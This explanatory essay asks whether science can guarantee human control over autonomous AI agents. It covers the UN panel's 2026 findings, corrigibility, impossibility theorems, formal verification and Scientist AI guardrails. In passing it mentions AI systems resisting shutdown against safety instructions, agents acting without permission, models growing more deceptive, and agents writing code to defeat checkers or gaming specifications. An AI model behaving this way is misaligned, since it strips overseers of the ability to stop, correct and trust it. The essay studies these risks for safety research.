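# Can science guarantee human control over autonomous AI agents?

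## What it would mean to guarantee control over an AI agent

AI agents are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a group of 40 scientists and other experts who report to United Nations member states on what research has established about AI. In the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the Panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It added that there is growing evidence of agents already doing so.

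The Panel did not define "guarantee", and the answer depends heavily on what the word means. If it means that failure is impossible, no scientist can guarantee that a bridge will stand or that an airliner will land. People still use both every day, relying on engineering evidence. It is much less clear whether anyone could produce evidence of that quality for an AI agent.

The UN General Assembly set the Panel's mandate in a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and may not work for the UN. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and their remit excludes military AI. A separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, handles policy. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the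 Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, defended this division at the launch. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. The Inquirer reported that a United States representative refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to how the UN had chosen the members.

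The text is a compromise that the members wrote in about a month and a half. At the launch, Ressa described it as the minimum on which they all agreed. According to the disclaimer at the front, however, the content represents a "broad consensus", and the Panel expects no member to endorse every point. So it would be wrong to say that all 40 experts endorse the sentence on guarantees. Still, keeping only what every member accepted, as Ressa described, would tend to remove alarming claims rather than add them.

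### Three claims behind one headline

Within a day, *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) had broadened the finding, reporting in the Kurdish outlet Rudaw that there was no scientific guarantee of AI remaining under human control. The article later quotes the Panel accurately, but its headline merges two separate statements from the executive summary. A third statement, from the UN's own press release, circulated alongside them.

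The statement about instructions is the narrowest. It means only that nobody can rule out an agent violating an instruction, and the violation might be trivial. At the briefing, Bengio made the broader point that there are no "technical guarantees that AI will follow our instructions, norms, or laws". Compliance with norms and laws would be harder to guarantee because they are often vaguer than instructions, and nobody can check a system against a rule they cannot state precisely.

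In its summary, the Panel also wrote that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". In the governance chapter, it wrote instead that such methods "remain underdeveloped", which leaves room for methods that exist but have not matured. In the security chapter, it counted keeping agents controllable among the "unsolved problems". None of these wordings means that people have lost control of the agents now in use.

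In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His statement is about outcomes, and it is a co-chair's remark, not a finding of the report. The report makes the weaker claim that the gap between AI's capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

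Whether an agent follows instructions, whether people can stop it and whether it causes a catastrophe are separate questions. An agent that obeys every instruction can still do catastrophic harm for a malicious user, while one that ignores an instruction about a document's layout harms almost nobody. An agent may also follow its instructions for years even though its owners have no dependable way to stop it if it disobeyed. These questions also require different evidence. One well-documented case is enough to establish that agents sometimes violate instructions. Showing that nobody could have stopped an agent takes much more evidence, and forecasting a catastrophe also requires considering who uses AI, what they want and how well other people can defend themselves.

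### Limiting, correcting and stopping

Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent runs in a loop. A language model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, then produces a command. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A person who asks an agent to fix a bug may approve the goal and the finished repair but none of the hundred steps in between. The Panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Longer tasks generally involve more steps that no person looks at. The Panel also insisted that evaluators examine the whole deployed system, meaning the model and its tools, environment and users, because the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous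 with another.

People control an agent when those responsible for it can limit, correct and stop it, even if it acts against their instructions. Limiting an agent means setting in advance what it can use, such as which files and accounts and how much money. Correcting it means changing its course or repairing what it has done. Stopping it means ending its activity and preventing it from resuming. Control is demanding because it must work even when the agent disobeys, since an agent that stops only when it would have stopped anyway is not under control.

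In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid set out what a person needs in order to override a machine. The person needs time to understand what the system is about to do, knowledge of the system's limits and the situation it is acting in, and practice at intervening. That knowledge must also come from somewhere other than the system itself. A judge who receives a recommended sentence from a computer, for example, can compare it with case law. An operator with no independent source may end up clicking "OK" at every prompt, which gives only an illusion of control. A person supervising an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes is in much the same position.

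Where people cannot step in fast enough, McDermid placed control in the decision whether to deploy the system, which requires justified confidence in some automatic safeguard. Computerised stock markets, for example, automatically suspend trading in a share when its value leaves a set range. Other systems cannot simply switch off. A driverless car has to reach the side of the road first, and a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid concluded that human control is always possible, which is true in his sense of the word because people can always decline to switch a system on. But someone who can only decide whether to release an agent has far less control than someone who can still stop it an hour later. An off switch also protects people only if the system does not resist it, and the Panel reported that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

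Some computer scientists have tried to define the missing condition exactly. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) starts from corrigibility, the proposal that an agent must follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The paper formally defines one variant, "shutdown instructability", and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. The requirement about influence matters as much as the one about obedience, because an agent could obey every order to stop and still be out of control if it kept its overseer from ever seeing a reason to give the order. Engineers can use definitions like this one as a target, but they still have to find out whether a particular agent has the property.

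Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. An agent can take a forbidden action without this happening. Suppose a company forbids its agent to delete customer records and the agent deletes some. If the staff notice, withdraw the agent's access and restore the records from a backup, they have kept control, even though the agent broke a rule. If the agent had first copied itself to computers the staff could not reach, and carried on there, they would have lost control. The cases differ in what people could still do after the deletion, and the same test applies to the incidents of 2026 in which agents acted on real systems without permission. Control can also be lost without a broken rule, if an organisation hands over so many decisions that nobody has the time or knowledge to intervene, while its agents do exactly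 as they were told.

### A number and a reason to believe it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wrote that a guarantee should consist of a number for the probability of something happening and "a reason to believe that number". This definition is usable even by readers who don't accept the rest of his essay, *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

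A guarantee needs both a stated limit on how often the agent disobeys and evidence that the limit holds. If a developer announces that its agent disobeys once in a million tasks but shows no data, outsiders have no reason to believe the figure. Months of careful testing are not enough either if the developer states no limit on the failure rate, because outsiders then have no claim to check.

A guarantee has the form P(F | C) ≤ p, where F is the failure, for example that the agent does not stop within ten seconds of a command. C is the conditions, including how much use the guarantee covers, and p is the limit on the probability of failure. The amount of use matters a great deal. Suppose good evidence supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 per task and failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure over n tasks can then be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 10,000 tasks.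 A service that runs a million tasks a day could average up to 100 failures a day. That might be tolerable for an agent that drafts emails but not for one that runs a power station.

The reason behind a guarantee can also be wrong, which limits how low a chance of failure the guarantee can support. Suppose an argument, if sound, limits the chance of failure to one in a billion. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the argument contains a mistake, and nobody can say how the agent would behave in that case, the guarantee cannot support a limit much below one in a hundred.

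The strongest basis for a guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Computer scientists call this formal verification, and it makes the chance of failure zero as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Aguirre gave the example of proving that a human can shut the program down. He wrote that programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hoped that AI tools for writing proofs would extend the method to much more complex programs and even to AI itself.

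A statistical bound is weaker. Testers run the agent many times, count the failures and calculate from that count how high the true failure rate could be. The result holds only for conditions like those of the test, so it is unreliable if the AI model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. A safety case is weaker still. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can draw on proofs and test results, but people have to judge whether these together support the conclusion. Agreement among experts is the weakest, because it adds no new evidence about the agent. Its worth depends on what the experts have seen and how good their judgement has been on similar questions.

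This ranking concerns how firmly a reason supports its conclusion, and a firmly supported conclusion may cover very little. For example, engineers might prove that the software around an agent blocks its access to the internet, but the proof would not cover what happens when an employee copies the agent's output to another machine. A rougher statistical bound on the complete system could be more useful to the people the system affects.

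### Certified does not mean free of risk

Engineers have long worked with guarantees that allow some risk of failure. An aviation authority must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. Certification is an assessor's formal finding that a system meets a stated standard. For a failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft, the customary limit is a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a type of failure with exactly that probability would occur about once every 20 years, and an aircraft can fail in many ways. The certificate means that the authority has examined the evidence and accepts the remaining risk.

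Aguirre pointed out that safety-critical industries calculate figures such as the mean time between failures and the expected number of accidents, and publish them with supporting evidence in safety cases. With this practice in mind, he proposed a licensing scheme for AI whose requirements rise with the danger. A system strong in two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need official approval before training and, before release, a guarantee covering controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

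Researchers can estimate how often an agent fails, but science cannot set the authorised level. How many failures a society should accept, for what benefit and at whose risk, is a choice, and the Panel's mandate keeps its members out of such choices. For AI agents, even the estimate is difficult. The Panel found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, it wrote, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". On the Panel's account, an outside assessor of AI agents cannot count on an agreed standard, accepted test methods or access to the design, all of which an aviation authority has.

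The useful question is therefore whether any kind of evidence can support a stated limit on the chance that people lose control of an agent, with that limit low enough for the harm at stake. An unconditional promise of zero risk is the wrong thing to ask of science, for agents as for airliners. Another question is what developers owe the people who bear the risk until such evidence exists. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Others want empirical evidence before governments restrict anything. Both camps face what the Panel called an evidence dilemma, in which the evidence may come too late to act on.

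## Impossibility proofs from computability theory

Several computer scientists have argued that nobody could guarantee control over advanced AI, even in principle. They rely on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer. Nobody disputes its classic results, which date from the 1930s to the 1950s, but their implications for AI agents are much less clear. The results concern methods that work for every program, while a guarantee may concern a single agent.

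### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of working out, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops, while one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number never does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer correctly for every program and input.

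Suppose a program, D, could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A programmer could then use D to build another program, G, which reads the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when its input is its own code. If D outputs "stops", G runs forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D cannot be correct for every program.

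Running a program until it stops confirms that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. They have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any practical test, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

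In 1953 H. G. Rice extended Turing's result from stopping to program behaviour in general. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program answers every request correctly. For any computation, a programmer can write a wrapper that runs the computation first and then answers every request correctly. If the computation never finishes, the wrapper never answers anything. The checker would therefore determine whether any computation finishes, which is the halting problem. With small changes, this argument works for every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not work for properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is under a hundred lines long or contains a command to delete files, which are easy to check.

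### The containment proof

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. The paper assumes the best case for safety engineers, in which people have already defined harm in exact code. A containment system would then need a harm detector to block harmful programs and let the others run. The proof that no perfect detector exists takes four steps.

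1. Suppose that there is a program Harm(R, D) which, for every program R and input D, finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D harms people.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I. It runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I.
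4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. The answer is "yes" if T stops and "no" if T runs forever. Harm would thus solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.

This theorem is valid. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues added the assumptions that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input is as varied as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. They concluded that containment is "incomputable".

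The proof does not fully support the paper's title. The ability to simulate any program does not by itself make harm unpredictable. If a program has that ability but contains no command that acts on the outside world, it is harmless, and anyone reading the code can see this. The paper's definition of containment is also very demanding, since the system must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. An operator who blocks every run that looks doubtful keeps people safe without solving the halting problem, but loses some useful work.

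People can also control a program without predicting its behaviour. For example, a monitor can block a forbidden command as the program issues it. This works only if the harm is a recognisable event, such as a payment above a limit. If the monitor has to determine whether a seemingly harmless command will cause harm later, that requires prediction, so the theorem applies.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee and are confident "for all practical purposes" that these will not cause a disaster. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but wrote that computability theory cannot answer that question.

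### Theorems and informal arguments

The containment proof is one of more than 40 results in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021). Many of them, such as Arrow's theorem that no voting system can have every desirable property, come from neighbouring fields. The survey grades each result by whether anyone has proved it, and the grades vary widely for the claims closest to control of AI.

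| Claim | Content | Status in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontainability | Nobody can always recognise in advance that a superintelligence will do harm | Theorem |
| Unverifiability | No general method can verify all software or the behaviour of all intelligent agents | Theorem |
| Unverifiability of robot ethics | No general method can check a running robot's ethical and legal behaviour | Theorem |
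| Limits on preference deduction | Behaviour alone does not reveal what an agent wants, even to observers who favour simple explanations | Theorem |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman AI will do | Loose proof; no clear definition of "superhuman" |
| Uncontrollability | Humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence | Loose proof, under degenerate conditions |
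| Uninterruptibility | Under certain conditions nobody can switch an agent off | No general proof; results under limited assumptions |
| Unexplainability | For some decisions, no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible | No proof |

The claims about controlling an agent and switching it off matter most to an operator, but they have weaker support than the claims about verification. Brcic and Yampolskiy attributed both uncontainability and unverifiability to Rice's theorem, so the two results are more like applications of one old theorem than independent evidence.

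The uncontrollability claim comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and co-author of the survey. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he observed that researchers were trying to control highly capable AI without first showing that the problem has a solution. He set out to prove that it has none, and concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI.

His proof concerns what he calls explicit control, in which the AI takes every order literally, and it relies on orders that refer to themselves. A simple example is "Disobey this order", which nobody can consistently obey or disobey. According to the survey, the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control, including a human, and even to a person's control over himself. Employers manage their staff, and adults manage themselves, well enough for most purposes, so proving that perfect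 literal control is impossible does little to show whether an agent will stop when told to. The survey left open whether other forms of control are possible, such as an AI that uses common sense about what its user meant.

Yampolskiy also chose the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He pointed out that a solution for that case would cover the easier ones. An impossibility proof for the hardest case, however, leaves the easier ones open. He conceded that a tic-tac-toe program is "in every sense fully controllable", and today's agents lie somewhere between that program and a self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that, for the largest risks, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Anyone who accepts this must reject every guarantee that allows a small stated chance of failure, however good the evidence behind it. That is a view about how much risk is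 tolerable, and computability theory has no bearing on it.

### What undecidability leaves open

When a question is undecidable, no single method answers it correctly in every case, but particular cases may be easy, and programmers often prove facts about particular programs. The question can also be undecidable for a single program when its inputs vary. For example, no checker can answer correctly for every T and I given to HaltHarm. An agent that runs any code it receives poses a similar problem if its harmful actions depend on the outcome of that code. Its designers therefore have good reason to decide what code it can run and which actions that code can trigger.

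They can also restrict themselves to programs that a checker can handle. Pérez-Acle lists several examples already in use. The Linux operating system runs small programs called eBPF programs inside its core only if a checker can prove them safe. Proof-carrying code requires a program's supplier to attach a proof that the recipient's computer can check. The Ethereum network limits the computation that each transaction may use. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed such restrictions, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. They may be right about what such a machine needs, but they offered this as an engineering judgement and did not prove it.

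A checker may also be allowed to refuse some safe programs, as long as it admits every program its owner is obliged to run and no dangerous ones. Every error-free checker of this type does refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle showed how to use the checker to construct such a program, which searches for the checker's approval of the program's own code and performs the forbidden action if it finds that approval. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the program never performs the action and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the checker. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) contains a related result, that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain level of complexity. Its author took this as a reason to move towards proof-based verification.

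The wording of a rule also affects what anyone can check. If a rule requires an agent to stop eventually after a command, no finite record can show a violation, because an agent that is still running might still stop later. If the rule requires it to stop within ten seconds, a recording of the agent running past that limit is enough to show a violation. Even then, no finite record of compliance can confirm that the agent will always comply. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers to require something observable where possible, such as a program publishing a signed statement before it acts.

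Real computers are finite, which removes undecidability in principle. A computer with *m* bits of memory and no new input has 2ᵐ possible states. If it has not performed the forbidden action after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. But 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cleverer checker cannot always avoid a long computation. Even if the rule covers only a program's first T steps, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any verdict reached well before step T is then wrong, so a checker that never errs must in the worst case run for about T steps.

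Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects similar results for neural networks, the part of an AI system that developers train instead of writing by hand. Verifying even simple properties of one common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the problem belongs to a far harder class. Großmann argues that general guarantees may therefore be unavailable for complex AI systems in open-ended use. He adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

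Worst cases may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and watched each for a limited number of steps. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs are not very similar to AI agents, and Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how deployed agents behave. In his experiments, the programs that reliably defeated a checker were those designed to do so. The results are therefore only limited reassurance, because control must hold even when an agent acts against its instructions, and an agent that writes code could write a program designed to defeat a checker.

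### An attempt to close the exits

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to show that these ways out do not help. It defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite itself without restriction.

To answer the objection that computers are finite, Gumbau Mezquita used a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no method can certify safety across all possible finite computers at once. But he conceded that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite system. A cap on memory would also leave only a finite number of configurations to check. The practical obstacle for a particular machine is therefore the time a check takes, which Gumbau Mezquita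 overstates. He infers that some checks must take at least exponential time from the standard conjecture that the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ. That conjecture rules out only polynomial time, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

Gumbau Mezquita answered the concession by arguing that an AGI will not stay fixed. He modelled self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and asked whether a checker could tell which programs keep their safety status, safe or unsafe, through the change. Keeping that status under the rule is a property of a program's behaviour, so if some programs have this property and others lack it, Rice's theorem rules out a general checker. This step holds under the conditions he set.

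He then concluded that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe, but his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces a new version that can answer only for the input 0, if at all. The new version is never safe, so a checker that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem remains true in this example only because it also covers programs whose current safety nobody knows. The conclusion holds for some other rules, such as one under which the new version must first finish an arbitrary computation that the old version chose. The claim that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates is therefore too broad. Gumbau Mezquita noted that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications.

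In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also rejects having one AI supervise another. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss violations, and that an equally strong one needs a supervisor of its own. His first claim assumes that the supervisor only observes the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A system can indeed behave well on those inputs and badly on others, which is a weakness of all black-box tests. But a checker that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs with a short proof, and a small program can check a proof written by a much more capable system.

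The preprint appears to have no published reply. Pérez-Acle cites a later, retitled version as one of several related limits but does not examine its proofs.

### What the theorems rule out

Together, the sound results show that no program can take any other program as input, always finish, and correctly determine whether that program will ever do harm. Allowing occasional errors does not make such a test possible if it must still handle every program. Pérez-Acle proved that a test that used random choices and was right with a probability of at least two-thirds on every program could be turned into an error-free test, so it cannot exist either.

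None of these theorems rules out a stated limit on the chance that one particular agent fails under specified conditions. They also don't rule out a test that is accurate on most of the programs people actually write, or an off switch that works without predicting what the agent will do. A developer who wants to rely on any of these still has to produce evidence for the agent in question, which will be hardest for a system built around a large neural network that was not designed to be checked.

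## Mathematical proofs of safety for systems built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program. But a developer needs a proof about only one system, and can design that system to make a proof possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this strategy its name. In a guaranteed safe system, as the paper defines it, a quantitative guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

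Two of the 2024 paper's 17 authors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had made a bolder case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that provable safety is the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They proposed building computers from parts that each carry a proof, starting with sensors and memory chips. The 2024 paper also accepts guarantees weaker than proof, and recommends funding cheaper methods such as testing alongside proof.

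Dalrymple and colleagues compare the aim of proving AI systems safe with the history of bridge-building. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Nobody has such a theory for AI yet, and their paper is a plan for developing one.

### World model, specification and verifier

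A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For each state of the world and each action, it gives the possible next states and their probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown, such as how likely a user is to press the wrong button, the model can contain a set of probability distributions, and a cautious guarantee has to hold for every one.

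The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a value between 0 and 1 to a policy within a world model. A policy is the system's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen and done. The value could be the probability that a forbidden event never occurs. The verifier calculates this value, or a limit on it, and ideally produces a certificate that other people can check. In P(F | C) ≤ p, the specification defines the failure F, the world model supplies the conditions C, and the verifier establishes p. Dalrymple and colleagues leave society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation.

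Engineers don't need a world model if a rule concerns only outputs, such as a ban on ever displaying a password. They do need one for a rule against injuring anyone, because they have to work out the consequences of each output.

Any error in the model weakens the guarantee. Even if the verifier proves that a system never fails in the model, the model may have a chance of up to ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the proof then supports a probability of safety over n steps of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 43,200 in 30 days. Over that period, the proof supports a probability of safety of about 95.8% if ε is one in a million, and about 65% if ε is one in 100,000.

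### Grades of guarantee

The paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for verifiers is the longest, ranging from casual testing to proof.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests (1) or a standard set of tests (2) |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content to cover more cases |
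| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, from outside (4) or with a view of the system's internal states (5) |
| 6–7 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever (6), and looks first where failures seem most likely (7) |
| 8 | Also measures how much it has left uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Establishes a sound upper limit on the chance of failure, which a proof can put at zero |
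| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The authors think only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. They add that people don't need to understand a long formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to simplify the laws of physics without distorting them rank higher still. At level 5, engineers need no model because they prove that the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2, a hand-written formal rule for a limited property is at level 3, and a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts,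 is at level 7.

A high grade for one part does not make up for a low grade in another. A level 9 proof about a black-box simulator is firm, but its value in the real world depends on how closely the simulator matches that world.

### A drug pump that keeps to its limit

Imagine a hospital pump that gives a patient a painkiller. An AI agent built on a large language model reads the patient's vital signs and decides every minute how much to give. The doctors want the pump to deliver no more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes.

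The engineers place a short program between the agent and the pump's motor, and prove the dose limit for that program rather than for the language model. Each minute, the program adds up the doses it has recorded over the previous 59 minutes to get a total, S. If the agent requests r milligrams, the program delivers r or 10 − S, whichever is smaller. The total for the hour is then at most S + (10 − S) = 10 milligrams. S can never exceed 10, because those 59 minutes were part of an earlier hour that also met the limit. The proof holds for every request the agent could make, even if the agent is trying to give an overdose.

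The program uses a flow sensor to measure how much of the drug has passed. In their world model, the engineers assume that the sensor's readings are accurate to within 2%. If residue builds up on the sensor until it registers only half the real flow, the program will record 10 mg in an hour while the patient receives 20 mg. The proof contains no mistake, and its conclusion about the recorded doses holds however inaccurate the sensor is, but applying that conclusion to the patient's actual dose depends on the sensor being accurate.

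A second patient has a pump with a working sensor, but her kidneys are failing. If the pump gives 10 mg an hour and the body clears a fraction c of the drug each hour, the amount in the body just after each dose levels off at 10/c mg. A typical patient clears half the drug each hour and reaches 20 mg, but this patient clears only a tenth and reaches 100 mg. The pump never violates its specification, which limits the dose per hour but not the amount that builds up in the body.

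A better rule is that the amount in the body must never exceed 20 mg. If the amount is at most 20 mg and the next hourly dose is at most 20c mg, the new amount is at most (1 − c) × 20 + 20c = 20 mg, and repeating this step proves the rule for any number of hours. But the program needs the value of c for each patient. If nobody has measured it, the engineers can assume the slowest clearance they consider possible, say a tenth. The limit is then 2 mg an hour, and a typical patient levels off at 4 mg, a fifth of the usual amount, and remains in pain. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious models of this kind where they are feasible, but, as here, the caution can make a system less effective.

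Other gaps come from the agent's abilities. If it can send messages to the ward, it can advise a nurse to give an extra injection by hand, which neither rule covers. If the doctors add a requirement that the patient's reported pain stay low, the agent can meet it by sedating the patient too deeply to report anything. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. A measure that tracks what people want in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

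They could fairly object that neither pump was ever guaranteed safe, because their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. But no proof can establish that a model does this. The engineers have to judge it from tests of the sensor, clinical experience and knowledge of how staff behave, so a mathematical guarantee about a physical system always rests partly on empirical evidence.

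As a second safeguard, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that software should watch for signs that the world model is wrong while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup if it finds any. The pump could weigh the drug bag as well as measure the flow. If each method fails at most once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. But if a pharmacist fills the bag with a double-strength solution, both methods fail together, because their readings agree but are wrong about the dose.

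### Scientist AI

Engineers cannot write every world model by hand. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that would learn a world model and use it to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this design Scientist AI and justify it partly by the precautionary principle. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen.

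In the ideal version, the system weighs all the theories that fit the data:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system multiplies the chance of harm under each theory by the theory's probability, then adds the results. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the pump's sensor works, in which case the next dose has a 0.1% chance of harming the patient. It assigns the other 10% to the theory that the sensor registers half the flow, in which case the chance of harm is 30%. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report 0.1% and miss nearly all of the risk.

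Bengio and colleagues trace the risks of agents to their training. Developers train language models to imitate human text, which includes deception, and then often reward them for achieving goals. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people write and act as they do. Its training objective would not depend on what happens after it answers, so training would not reward it for influencing events. Its operators could also ask it to predict events in an imagined world where it does not exist. That would prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote.

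Such a system could act as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and software blocks the action if an estimate exceeds a limit people have set. The agent can be as opaque as any current model, since safety would come from the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power. They argue mathematically that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities given the data and the system's starting assumptions, and that more computation makes training more likely to come close to it. Experiments suggest that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

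This claim depends on several assumptions. Training must approach the best solution, although calculating exactly over all theories is usually infeasible and a neural network has to approximate the result. The theories must include one close enough to the truth, and the data must contain signs of the harm in question. The network must also not develop goals during training. Bengio and colleagues propose several precautions against this, but an argument about the fully trained system does not by itself cover the partly trained one that people will actually use.

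Even if all of this holds, the estimates may still be far off today, because convergence only describes where they will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues put probabilistic inference with this kind of convergence at level 6 of their scale for verifiers, below the strong guarantees. An operator who relies on the guardrail needs a limit on its current error, especially if the agent can search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that can think of a million harmful actions will have about 100 that the guardrail would pass.

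Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build the Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and called them essential to "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale". LawZero therefore describes the large-scale training as work still to do, along with the evaluation that would test the claim about computing power. The donation makes that experiment possible but is not evidence for the design.

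### Modelling people and living things

A proof is about symbols, which engineers have to connect to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal analysis to search for design errors in part of the landing system for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The analysis covered the design's behaviour for all permitted inputs but not the parachute, the dust or a defective transistor, and nobody claimed that it proved the rover would land.

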